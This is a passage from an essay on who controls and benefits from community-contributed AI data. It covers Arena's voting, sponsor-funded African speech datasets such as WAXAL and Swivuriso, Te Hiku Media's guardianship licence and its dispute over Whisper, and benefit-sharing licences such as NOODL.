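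The charge is stronger when it concerns the site's rules. In the 2024 policy, the organisers promised to involve the community "in deciding any changes in the evaluation process". In later versions, they say only that community feedback drives many of the changes. Users did shape the new website, and the organisers reviewed more than 1,000 suggestions for it. But the organisers presented the company and the paid service as decisions they had already made. The outsiders who most visibly changed the rules were researchers, many employed by a competitor, who had two million battles to analyse.

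Voters have little control over Arena, as a change in 2026 showed. In March, Arena began turning 10 per cent of direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. In May, it announced that votes from these battles would count towards the leaderboard, including votes it had already collected. Users could skip the vote or leave the site, but they had no way to refuse collectively.

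In *$100M in eight months*, a message thanking users, chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos wrote, "Much like democracy, participation is critical". The comparison is misleading because Arena's voters can only rate the products on offer, whereas citizens of a democracy can replace the people who make the rules. Calling that democratic representation is participation-washing. It would be co-optation if Arena also used the votes as evidence that the public supported its rules or its business. Angelopoulos comes close to this when he tells voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values".

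Arena tells users on its help page that it may share their conversations with AI companies after removing identifying details. It is less clear how many users understand that Arena is also a business. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that many people "still see us as like an open-source project".

The company clearly controls what the voters produce, since it decides who receives the conversations and on what terms. It is harder to establish whether the company also gets most of the benefit. In its message of thanks, it reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, so annualised revenue of $100 million comes to about $10 per visitor a year, before the costs of staff and software. Someone who regularly uses expensive models on the site may well get more than $10 worth of value.

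The voters' work has a market price. Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, which supply AI developers with paid human judgments. Felicis, one of Arena's main investors, wrote that the public's judgments increasingly "fuel" Arena's revenue. Voters get no share of that money and had no chance to negotiate one. The organisers can reply that nobody would have paid for scattered votes without the site, statistics and reputation they built.

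The argument that companies captured Arena's benefits is strongest for the model developers. Four companies received more than three-fifths of the data from a project that presented itself as open and community-driven. This was partly because they had complementary resources, such as popular models and their own servers, but also because of rules on private testing and on how models were sampled and retired, which the organisers could have written differently. A small lab can use the published votes to check the ranking, but to train on recent questions it also needs the conversations, which Arena shares privately with developers that are testing unreleased models.

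## Who owns and who controls data collected with outside money

Arena holds its users' conversations and decides which companies receive them. But when a sponsor pays other organisations to collect data, those who own the data often do not control it. The organisations may legally own the recordings even though anyone, including the sponsor and its competitors, can use them freely. The value of such ownership depends on what the owner can still do.

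### Six rights over a shared resource

In a 1992 article on fisheries, *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, the political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom divided ownership into five rights. Each right has an equivalent for a speech dataset. The table adds a sixth, the right to income, because many people can profit from the same recordings at once.

| Right | In a fishery | For a speech dataset |
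|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the fishing ground | Open or download the files |
| Withdrawal | Catch fish | Use the recordings, for example to train a model |
| Management | Set rules for fishing and improve the ground | Decide what the dataset contains, correct it and issue new versions |
| Exclusion | Decide who may enter | Decide who may have the files |
| Alienation | Sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion | The same |
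| Income | Receive a share of what others earn from their catch | Receive a share of what others earn from the recordings |

People can hold some of these rights without the rest. Schlager and Ostrom call someone with only access and withdrawal rights an authorised user. A claimant also has management rights, a proprietor has exclusion rights as well, and only an owner can also sell or lease those powers. They put most weight on the difference between using a resource and helping to write the rules for its use. An authorised user may do well under the current rules, but other people can change them.

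Legal rights can also differ from what happens in practice. The State of Maine owns the lobster grounds off its coast, and anyone with a licence may fish there. But in many harbours local lobstermen kept outsiders away by cutting the ropes on their traps. Each trap on these defended grounds caught 60 per cent more lobsters than traps on neighbouring open grounds. In a sample of only 27 lobstermen, those on defended grounds earned an average of $22,929 a year and the others $16,449.

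Control without legal backing is easily lost. Fishers in Valença, Brazil, divided an estuary among themselves and drew lots for places, but they had no legal right to keep anyone out. The government then arranged bank loans for nylon nets. The fishers did not qualify, but wealthy people nearby did and hired crews to fish the estuary. Violence followed, and the old and new crews overfished the estuary until everyone abandoned it.

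Unlike lobsters, recordings do not run out, so the right to exclude others from data is valuable for a different reason. It lets the holder ask for something in return for the files, such as money, a free service or access to the finished model.

### What an open licence leaves the owner

An owner who publishes data under CC BY 4.0, the current version of the attribution licence, gives up most of that bargaining power. The licence is irrevocable, so even if the owner takes the files offline, anyone who has a copy may keep using and sharing it. The owner can still act against users who give no credit, if it can find them, but users who promptly correct the omission regain their rights. The owner can also sell the copyright, but the buyer must honour the licence, so few companies would pay much for it.

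Schlager and Ostrom point out that fishers who decide to admit more people are using their right of exclusion, not selling it. A university that publishes its recordings is also using that right, not losing it to someone else. But while the fishers can tighten their rules next season, the university can do so only for recordings it has not yet released. The important decision therefore comes before publication, and the sponsor may have made it.

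### WAXAL

WAXAL, named after a Wolof word for "speak", is a dataset of African speech that Google paid for and released in February 2026. The work ran from January 2021 to March 2024 (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, *WAXAL*, 2026). According to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana led data collection for 13 languages, and Digital Umuganda led it for another five. The companies Media Trust and Loud and Clear helped make the studio recordings.

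Most participants described pictures in their own language, in their normal surroundings. The pictures covered at least 50 topics and came from Open Images, a Google collection. Paid local experts transcribed about a tenth of the speech. For synthetic voices, the partners initially contracted 72 voice actors, half of them women, to read prepared scripts. In *WAXAL*, Google's update on the project, Siyavora and Diack (2026) report that some participants spent project money building their own recording booths.

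The collection has grown since its launch.

| Account | Languages | All speech, in hours | Transcribed speech, in hours | Studio recordings, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, February 2026 | 21 | Over 11,000 | 1,250 | Over 20 |
| First version of the research paper | 21 | Not given | 1,250 | 186 |
| Update, March 2026 | 27 | Not given | 1,846 | Over 565 |
| Revised research paper | 27 | Over 14,100 | 2,340 | 247 |

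The studio totals are inconsistent, but the amount of transcribed speech has nearly doubled.

Google says the partners keep ownership of the data they collected. IT-Online described this as "full ownership" and a new framework for fair partnerships. In TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa’s 2,000 languages* (2026), Abdoulaye Diack, who manages the programme at Google, said that Google had mostly provided guidance and funding, and that the data "belongs to the partners we work with".

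The claim may be legally correct but misleading about the partners' power. Google says the licence is CC BY 4.0, though van Gassen disputes this in an audit. If Google is right, the partners own recordings that any company may use without asking or paying them. Google also distributes the combined dataset from its own Hugging Face account and answers questions about it, so it controls the version that most people will download, though the partners can publish their own parts separately.

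The revised paper calls this a "community-owned partnership model", but universities, a start-up and media companies own the data, not the people who spoke. According to Diack and colleagues, the speakers agreed to a release "for research purposes under a permissive license". The licence also allows commercial products, which a speaker who mainly remembered the word "research" might not expect.

Google can therefore gain from WAXAL without owning it. Diack and colleagues fine-tuned several speech models on the transcribed recordings in 19 languages. The average word error rate of Google's Gemma 3n fell from 98 to 43 per cent. The rate for OpenAI's Whisper fell by a similar proportion, from 122 to 51 per cent (it can exceed 100 because invented words count as errors), and Meta's MMS improved less. Competitors can benefit from data that Google paid for. But even the improved Gemma got more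 than two words in five wrong. The tests also do not show which commercial products, if any, use the recordings.

Google has a commercial interest in the subject. Manyika (2026), in *AI for everyone in every language*, writes that the company is building models to understand living languages "exactly as they are expressed". Data collection ended almost two years before the combined release. Google's contracts with the partners determine whether it could train models on the recordings during that time. Such a head start might be worth more to a company than legal ownership of them.

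The partners had their own reasons for taking part. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Makerere told IT-Online that the data had strengthened local research and supported projects led by students and staff. Isaac Wiafe of the University of Ghana said it had helped the university build its own language resources and train AI researchers. He said more than 7,000 volunteers joined there because they wanted their languages to have a place in the digital future. Both were speaking at Google's launch, where they were unlikely to criticize the project.

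However, the partners' later work supports what they said. They published a 5,000-hour collection in five Ghanaian languages, which TechCabal reports led to a maternal health chatbot. Siyavora and Diack also describe the first open dataset of Akan speech from people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and stammering. Researchers elsewhere used WAXAL to build the models in *WaxalNet*, and that project offered co-authorship to the unpaid native speakers who checked enough of the output.

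### Cohere's Aya project

In 2023 Cohere's research arm began Aya, a project to make language models work in more languages. About 3,000 people in 119 countries, most of them volunteers, wrote and corrected examples of requests and good answers, used to teach a model to follow instructions.

In February 2024 Cohere released about 204,000 of these examples in 65 languages. It also released Aya 101, a model covering 101 languages, and a much larger collection of data, mostly existing datasets that the project had translated or reformatted. Cohere released all of this under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work.

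Cohere then used the volunteers' examples to help train Aya 23, which it built on its own commercial Command models and released in May 2024. Anyone can download Aya 23, but its licence forbids commercial use. A volunteer who wants to sell a translation service can build it with the original examples or the older Aya 101 model, but would need Cohere's permission to use Aya 23.

Cohere also decided which languages the newer model, Aya 23, would support. Aya 101 included Hausa, Yorùbá, Zulu and several other African languages, whereas none of the 23 languages in Aya 23 is native to sub-Saharan Africa. Covering fewer languages made the model better at each of them. But volunteers who had worked on Yorùbá got no direct benefit from Aya 23, although they had helped build a project that gave Cohere data, experience and publicity.

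### African Next Voices and Swivuriso

African Next Voices collects speech in several countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The Gates Foundation provides most of the money and Meta provides some of the rest, three of the project's leaders write in The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025). TechCabal puts the project's output at 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages.

The South African part, Swivuriso, has about 3,000 hours of speech in seven languages. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Swivuriso* that speakers signed consent contracts, recorded about an hour each, mostly at home, and were paid at rates that varied by language. For the unscripted recordings, speakers of each language wrote at least 2,000 questions directly in that language and could adapt the topics to South African life. WAXAL's participants instead responded to pictures from a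 Google collection.

Swivuriso also has a CC BY 4.0 licence, even though its team includes Chijioke Okorie and Vukosi Marivate, who had criticised what such licences allow companies to do with donated speech. The team chose it mainly for access, because researchers in poorer countries often struggle to obtain restricted datasets, and open ones have helped neglected languages before. But Marivate and colleagues concede that their choice "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African data, because such licences can weaken a community's control and do not require users to return any benefit.

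The licence also limits the team's ability to prevent misuse. Swivuriso comes with a statement that restricts voice cloning, but CC BY 4.0 does not allow extra legal restrictions, so the statement works more as a request than as a condition of the licence. Privacy law may protect the speakers separately.

The team has withheld about 5 per cent of the recordings as a private test set for future competitions between models, and it can still decide who sees those recordings. It publishes the rest through its own accounts, whereas Google distributes WAXAL.

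Marivate and colleagues owned the data but could not make full use of it. They trained their models on a machine with two graphics processors and stopped after a fixed number of steps, because they lacked the resources to continue until the models stopped improving. Even so, Whisper's error rate on Setswana fell from 223 to 13 per cent. A company with more computing power can download the same recordings and train on them for longer.

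### Who holds which rights

The table covers the six rights as they apply to the published data, with access and withdrawal combined as "use". It is based on the licences and the projects' own descriptions, and private contracts could add other rights.

| Party | Use | Management of the official version | Exclusion | Sale of rights | Income from others' use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAXAL's partners | Yes | Their own parts | Only users who break the licence | Yes, but the buyer must honour the licence | None required |
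| Google | Yes | Distributes the combined version | No | No | None required |
| Swivuriso's team | Yes | Yes | Users who break the licence, and anyone from the private test set | Yes, but the buyer must honour the licence | None required |
| Gates Foundation and Meta | Yes | No | No | No | None required |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Commercial users from Aya 23, but not from the Aya data | Its own models | None from the data, but it can charge businesses for Aya 23 |
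| Speakers and volunteers | Yes | No | No | No | None beyond any payment for taking part |
| Everyone else | Yes | No | No | No | None required |

Google has few formal rights to WAXAL beyond those of anyone who downloads it, so it did not buy an exclusive asset. The speakers, whose voices make up the collection, have no more rights to it than the public does. The largest practical differences, which the table does not show, are in who has the computers and customers to profit from the data and who set the terms before recording began.

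### Thuy and the results of successful inclusion

Many company projects do not release the data. In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) imagine such a project to examine the promise that better AI will benefit the people who help improve it. They draw on their experience as AI researchers in companies and universities.

Thuy is an activist in Vietnam who works to preserve the country's culture. A technology company invites her and others to label photographs of Vietnamese cultural objects so that its image generator will depict the objects correctly. Thuy is glad to help. The company pays her once, keeps the data and the model, and does not consider sharing ownership.

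If the project works, the company has a better product than its competitors and can charge for it. Advertising agencies, textbook publishers and freelance artists can produce accurate pictures of Vietnam cheaply. Vietnamese users can too, if they can afford the subscription, have a reliable internet connection and find the software easy to use. Thuy may have to pay for improvements that depended on her knowledge.

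Some of the harm would come from the project's success. A publisher that once paid Vietnamese experts to check its illustrations may decide it no longer needs them. Anyone who wants to impersonate Vietnamese people, spread false stories or make violent images could also do so more convincingly. Dalal and colleagues add that appearing more often in the media does not by itself improve anyone's income or political position.

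The rights in the table would help with some of these problems, but not with a village's poor internet connection. A share of the income would compensate Thuy when the company profits, and might make up for the lost consulting work, but it would not stop impersonation. For that, Thuy's group would need a say in management, such as the power to require safeguards, or a right to exclude certain users.

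The scenario omits some benefits. A Vietnamese teacher might use the tool to illustrate lessons that no publisher would pay for, and the old version would have kept producing insulting or inaccurate pictures. Dalal and colleagues want companies to tell participants which benefits are likely and what each one depends on. They do not argue against including such communities, but they think a single payment is a poor basis for claiming that a whole community will be better off.

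### What sponsors pay for and what they choose

The best argument for sponsors is that much of this data would not exist without them. Recording people in the field, transcribing their speech and hiring studios takes years of funding. Google released WAXAL on terms that let OpenAI and Meta benefit, and African start-ups can build products on it without paying Google for access to its models. TechCabal asked Diack whether the project might make developers dependent on Google. Diack acknowledged the tension but thought doing nothing would be worse, and said what mattered most was "that we are not left behind".

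Sponsors have the most influence at the start, when they decide what to fund. WAXAL covers 27 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. Its two parts, spontaneous speech and clear studio voices, were designed for systems that can listen and talk at the same time, according to Siyavora and Diack. Such systems would help people who cannot read. But many African languages also lack tools such as dictionaries, spell-checkers and keyboards, according to The Conversation, and a community that wanted one of those first would have needed a different sponsor.

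Funding offers often specify the licence too. The Rockefeller Foundation described an earlier round of grants much as WAXAL was described, saying the datasets would be "locally developed and owned" and openly accessible to the rest of the world. Many researchers want to publish openly anyway, as Swivuriso's team did. Whether the partners really chose the terms depends on whether they could have picked a stricter licence and still received the money.

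Partners have more power to negotiate if they can turn to other sponsors. Digital Umuganda worked on WAXAL with Google's money and had earlier collected Kinyarwanda speech with support from the German development agency. But sponsors are beginning to coordinate. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation brought together Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation and dozens of other organisations to improve AI in underrepresented languages, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). Coordination could prevent several sponsors from paying for the same recordings while other languages get nothing. But if the members also agreed on standard licence terms, a university that disliked those terms would have fewer alternative sponsors.

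## Refusing access to community data

A community that dislikes sponsors' terms can collect its own data and decide who may use it. The best-known example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, which has turned companies away and built its own speech technology.

### Te Hiku Media's recordings

During the 20th century, the share of Māori who spoke te reo Māori, the Māori language, fell from 90 to 12 per cent within a generation, according to an article republished by 1619 Education. After long supporting the language's erasure, the government made it an official language in 1987 and began to fund tribal radio stations in 1990. Te Hiku Media, which belongs to five tribes, opened that year.

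By 2017 the station had digitised thousands of hours of broadcasts, including interviews with elders who had spoken te reo from birth. Staff wanted to transcribe them, but the work was slow, and software could do it faster only after training on transcribed speech. To get this training data, Te Hiku asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, as Common Voice does, because many learners could read te reo aloud better than they could write down what they heard (MIT Technology Review, *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people*, 2022).

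In 2018, speakers across New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in ten days, according to Birhane and colleagues. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024), Te Hiku's own description of its research, gives the campaign's total as nearly 400 hours.

Soon after the recording app first appeared, an American translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku's team regarded this as "indigenous data theft", according to the UN telecommunications agency, ITU. Keoni Mahelona, one of the project's founders, expected companies to profit from such data and then charge Māori for the resulting services. In 2023 Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said that the station had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, as reported in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI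 learns their languages*.

Te Hiku built its first speech recogniser with free software from Mozilla. It later trained a second model that handles both te reo and New Zealand English, because many speakers switch between them mid-conversation. The error rate on Te Hiku's own test fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The station also produced a transcription service called Kaituhi, a pronunciation app called Rongo, and a synthetic Māori voice.

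This took money as well as volunteers. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding. The government is also paying for Papa Reo, a seven-year programme to help other small language communities build similar tools. At a conference in late 2025, Jones said that each community must control its own data and proposed a network of small, Indigenous-owned computing centres (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*).

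Te Hiku does not refuse everyone. It has worked with the University of Auckland to transcribe a sound archive, and it prioritizes requests from Indigenous communities. A conference biography published by RANZCP, a psychiatrists' college, describes Jones as an advocate of language data licensing. The station seems to want control over the terms of use, and refusal is one way to get it.

### Guardianship and the Kaitiakitanga Licence

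Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian (*kaitiaki* in Māori) of the recordings, not their owner. The word comes from *tiaki*, to care for or protect, and *kaitiakitanga* means guardianship. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, the station's 2022 account of its principles, explains that a guardian has duties to the people in the recordings, to their ancestors and descendants, and to the tribes they come from.

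A guardian of data holds it for others and must be able to justify each use to them. It is not free to sell the data, neglect it or give it away, as an owner is. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, Te Hiku claims the rights of management and exclusion but not the right to sell those rights. Unlike an ordinary owner, it also accepts an obligation to return any benefit to the source of the data.

The Kaitiakitanga Licence turns this into conditions. There are several versions, and the table gives the main terms for three of Te Hiku's services.

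| Service | Guardian of the user's data | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo API, which lets other programs use Te Hiku's speech models | Whoever submitted the data | Users may not carry out surveillance or tracking, mine Māori data or build collections of Māori text or speech |
| Kaituhi | Whoever uploaded the data | Users may not build Māori datasets or language models |
| Rongo | Te Hiku, for recordings that the user chooses to share | Te Hiku may use them only in ways that fit Māori values and help the language |

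Without the ban on building datasets, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through Kaituhi and train a rival model on the transcripts. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) reports the restrictions on the API and says that its users must also sign a legally binding agreement.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* is vaguer than a Creative Commons licence. Access depends on whether Te Hiku judges that the applicant's intentions fit *tikanga*, or Māori customs and protocols. The licence also describes itself as a "living license" that will change as necessary. Te Hiku can therefore respond to uses that nobody foresaw, which it could not do under an irrevocable licence, but a start-up might hesitate to build a business on terms that could change.

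The agreement also binds only those who sign it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. A company that never applies for access can therefore ignore most of what the licence requires, unless doing so breaks another law, such as copyright.

Similar ideas appear in the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. An earlier set of principles, called FAIR, had urged scientists to make data easy to find, access, combine and reuse. CARE adds four considerations about people:

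- **Collective benefit.** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data, as a group and not only as individual customers.
- **Authority to control.** They should be able to govern data about their people, lands and culture.
- **Responsibility.** Those who use the data should show how their work supports the people it came from.
- **Ethics.** The rights and wellbeing of those people should guide every stage, from collection to later reuse.

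CARE does not require a community to keep its data closed. A tribe could publish all its data and still satisfy the second principle, as long as it made that decision itself. In October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga, a data organisation that works for a national group of tribal leaders, issued a framework for AI. The organisation's lead technician said at the time that Māori data sovereignty was "really not about restriction", according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025).

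### Whisper and the limits of control

The case for refusing companies access depends on three premises: that controlling the data gives a community control over the technology, that outsiders' tools do harm, and that the organisation refusing has the right to speak for the community. The first became harder to defend in September 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that is free to use and works in dozens of languages, including te reo Māori.

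OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to Context, this included 1,381 hours of te reo, more than three times what Te Hiku's campaign had collected. Te Hiku had not agreed to this. OpenAI has not published a list of the recordings, so outsiders cannot tell whether Te Hiku's broadcasts were among them.

The first versions of Whisper were poor at te reo. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, gives word error rates for FLEURS, a standard multilingual test. In te reo, the smallest model had an error rate of 94.5 per cent and the best, large-v2, had 38.5 per cent. In English, large-v2's rate was about 4 per cent.

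Te Hiku's 10 per cent and the 38.5 per cent come from different tests, so the lower figure does not by itself show that Te Hiku's model is better. As that model improved on recordings of elders, it got worse on FLEURS, which contains no speech of that kind. Each model's score therefore depends heavily on whose te reo the test contains.

Te Hiku's staff responded with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). In a passage that Willison quotes, they asked where the makers of such models got their Indigenous data, who gave them access to it, and who gave them the right to release something derived from it. OpenAI did not respond to Context's request for comment. Te Hiku also tried training Whisper further on te reo and New Zealand English. According to a summary by Best of AI, the error rates fell considerably, but the station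 said it would not use such a model in its products.

A release like this is hard to undo. On Hugging Face, a user called mmitchell proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without te reo. Even if OpenAI had agreed, anyone who had already downloaded the old version could have kept using it. Whisper is still the default open speech recogniser four years later, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), and developers have trained other recognisers on its output.

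Companies can also find willing partners. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* describes how the Māori Language Commission, a public body, helped Google create a voice that pronounces Māori place names correctly. The commission became the first guardian of the word list. Te Hiku's refusal did not affect the commission's decision to help.

So withholding data did not let Te Hiku decide whether machines would understand te reo. It still achieved three narrower things.

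First, the station kept material that a company would struggle to replace. Its test set includes recordings of four native speakers born before 1930, who learned te reo in homes with little English. A company can find plenty of modern broadcasts online, but it cannot record more people of that generation.

Second, OpenAI cannot present Whisper as a collaboration with Te Hiku. Birhane and colleagues count collective refusal as a form of participation. Refusal is an effective defence against co-optation, because a company cannot use the reputation of people who publicly turned it down. It is a weaker defence against capture, since the company may get what it needs elsewhere.

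By refusing access to its recordings, Te Hiku kept bargaining power that it would have lost under an open licence. It can still offer the recordings to a partner on conditions, including a share of the benefits.

### Whether outsiders' tools do harm

The clearest evidence of poor work by outsiders concerns FLEURS itself. Duncan and colleagues assessed its Māori portion as they would a student's writing. The sentences, translated from English Wikipedia articles, contained beginners' grammar, misplaced accents and odd word choices. One translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for something physically or emotionally heavy. There appeared to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language badly.

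Te Hiku built its own test, Te Taumata, from real interviews and meetings.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

Developers who trust a faulty test may choose the wrong model, and learners may copy a machine's mistakes. The risk to learners is greater for te reo Māori than for English, because New Zealand has only about 71,000 highly proficient speakers who could correct those mistakes. Duncan and colleagues documented errors in a dataset but did not measure whether anyone's te reo had got worse.

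Some of the errors may also be temporary. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) says ChatGPT answers questions fluently in the standard te reo of schools and national television. Such fluency weakens the complaint about mistakes, but it adds to the concern that machines will spread the standard form at the expense of tribal dialects.

If a company is going to release a Māori speech recogniser anyway, refusing it the best recordings could even leave users with a worse tool. Te Hiku can reply that better recordings would also make the company's product harder to compete with, and that it would rather people used a tool whose makers are accountable to Māori. That reply is convincing only while Te Hiku's own tools are good enough and easy enough to get.

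Te Taka Keegan, a Māori computer scientist at the University of Waikato, agrees with Te Hiku that Indigenous people should build their own language technology, but he accepted funding from Google to do so. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), he used an unrestricted gift from the company to build a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect.

The voice needed less than eight hours of good recordings, IEEE Spectrum reports. This is encouraging for small communities, but a company might also need only one willing speaker to make its own voice. A speech recogniser is harder to build from one person's recordings because it has to recognise many different people's speech.

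### Who can refuse on behalf of Māori

Jones told Context, "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori." Māori make up around 17 per cent of New Zealand's population. They belong to many tribes, and no single body can make that decision for all of them.

Te Hiku has a good claim to speak for its own tribes. Elders met in 2013 at Mahimaru, a tribal meeting place, and passed two resolutions that set the direction of the station's digital work. The station's trustees represent the five tribes, and it has spent decades earning people's trust. But 84 per cent of the tribes' members live outside the Far North, and the 2018 recordings came from speakers across the country, many of whom presumably belonged to other tribes.

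Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in technology and ethics, was an early critic. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, Taiuru responded to Te Hiku's campaign against the translation company Lionbridge. Taiuru praised the station's work but saw a conflict of interest, since Te Hiku was competing with Lionbridge to digitise the language. Taiuru argued that te reo was an official language that nobody owned, and that campaigners had fought for people to share it. Taiuru also thought that automatic translation would hurt licensed interpreters and native speakers, no matter who built it.

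By 2023 Taiuru was warning in Context that Indigenous peoples would be "re-colonised" without sovereignty over their data. The two positions are compatible if the language is separate from the recordings. Anyone may learn te reo, teach it or write software for it, but that does not entitle them to a recording of an elder's interview.

This distinction also sets a reasonable limit on Te Hiku's authority. People gave it recordings on the understanding that it would look after them, so it can refuse to pass them on. It has no comparable mandate to stop another tribe from working with Google, or a speaker from recording the same sentences for OpenAI. Its objection to Whisper is strongest where the audio came from people who never agreed to that use, and weaker as a claim that no outsider should build a Māori speech recogniser without permission.

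### The cost of closing

The most serious risk is that Indigenous groups that withhold knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own people, which stops them from passing it on. Te Hiku acknowledges this risk in its account of its principles. The station tries to avoid it by publishing programmes and tools for Māori audiences while restricting the underlying data.

Refusing access also hinders researchers. Te Hiku does not release Te Taumata, which keeps companies from training on the questions but prevents outsiders from checking the 10 per cent error rate. A small team elsewhere in New Zealand may have little other data to work with. A University of Waikato report on training a Māori language model notes that such models need a lot of text and that the Māori population is small.

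Such a team can ask Te Hiku for access, but someone has to read each request, which an open licence would not require. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) warns that the station is small and cannot respond to everyone.

Refusing access also raises a question of fairness, because Te Hiku built its models with free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA, and with public money, but does not offer its data on equally open terms. The reason given in the licence is much the same as Okorie and Omino's, that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology. This is a better reason for treating a large company differently than for turning away a poorly funded researcher.

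The same problem arises on a much larger scale when websites try to keep AI companies out. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, published *Consent in Crisis*, an audit of 14,000 web domains that supply common AI training sets. Many sites had begun to use robots.txt, a file in which a site can ask automated visitors to stay away. Within a year, such requests came to cover about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. *Consent in Crisis* warned that the requests would affect academic and non-commercial projects as well as companies.

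Barriers to crawling have since become firmer. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and tested a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for access. A large developer can pay, and may already hold copies from before the restrictions. A university group that starts later has neither the money nor the earlier copies. It is also more likely to obey a robots.txt file, which a company can ignore.

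General barriers therefore probably hurt small researchers more, but the audit measured restrictions, not their effects on different users. Who is hurt depends on the type of barrier. A price favours whoever has money, and a blanket ban treats a student and OpenAI alike. Te Hiku's rules favour Indigenous communities over companies, but they require judging applicants one by one.

### Vavanagi

Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers. Members of a WhatsApp group for the language were discussing slow progress on a Bible translation and wondered whether AI could help. One member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding tools to build Vavanagi, a website where people translate English sentences into Hula.

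*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) reports that 77 translators and four reviewers have produced 12,124 sentence pairs. The group finished its first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and another 1,500 in three days. Reviewers, who also run the WhatsApp group, approved 91 per cent of sentences at the first attempt. The technology cost less than $20 in total. Hula speakers in towns, who tend to have more money but use the language less, pay into a fund that gives village translators 0.10 kina per sentence, or roughly 1,200 kina for the whole collection.

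Collecting and governing data can therefore cost far less than Te Hiku's $15 million, though that money also paid for working products, and Vavanagi has not yet trained a model. Olewale and colleagues plan to build a translation system first and a speech recogniser later.

Vavanagi also depends on Google for storage, because it keeps its records in the company's Firebase database service. Te Hiku built its own platforms partly because it objected to the rights that Google's general terms give the company over uploaded material. The terms for developers' databases are different, but Google still runs the servers, and the Hula group would have to move its data if the service closed or became expensive.

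Refusal would probably be more effective for Hula than it was for te reo. OpenAI could find more than a thousand hours of Māori audio online because New Zealand has Māori radio, television and schools. A company that wanted Hula audio would find very little and might have to ask the community. But Hula has only 10,000 potential users, so few companies have a commercial reason to ask, and Olewale and colleagues mention no offer that the group has had to accept or refuse.

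## Licences that require benefits to be shared

Te Hiku has to judge applicants one by one, while a university that uses an open licence gives up most of its bargaining power. Some African lawyers and AI researchers have tried to avoid both problems by writing licences with different terms for different users. Anyone may use the data, but users who can afford it must give something in return.

The main example is the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), whose first two words are Igbo for "raising a community". Okorie and Omino drafted it with colleagues in South Africa and Kenya and launched it in September 2024. The South African company Lelapa AI drew on it for the Esethu Licence, published in 2025.

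### How NOODL works

NOODL starts from an attribution and share-alike licence, like CC BY-SA, and adds an obligation that depends on the user's country. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary from Omino's research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, goes through the clauses. In practice there are four steps:

1. The provider publishes the data under NOODL and decides what benefit it wants from users in rich countries.
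2. Users find out which group they belong to. A country counts as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income.
3. Users in developing countries can start work at once and pay nothing. Users elsewhere must first provide the benefit, which could be money, computing time or a joint project.
4. All users must credit the people the provider names. If they share an adapted version, they must put it under NOODL or similar terms.

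Users who break the terms lose their rights, but they regain them if they correct the breach within 30 days.

The share-alike condition applies only when someone shares adapted material. A company that trains a model, keeps it on its own servers and sells access may never do so. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a report for Open Future, recalls that free-software developers wrote the AGPL licence to close the same gap. The duty to provide a benefit is stronger here because it applies before any use.

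The designers also describe a limit on sales that seems to work against their aims. According to Okorie and Omino, users in developing countries may sell products made with the data only outside those countries. A Nairobi start-up could sell a Luo dictation app in Toronto, where it would have few customers, but not in western Kenya. The limit would stop the start-up from charging the people who supplied the recordings, but it would also cut local developers off from their main market. It is unclear whether the same limit would apply to a foreign company that had provided a benefit.

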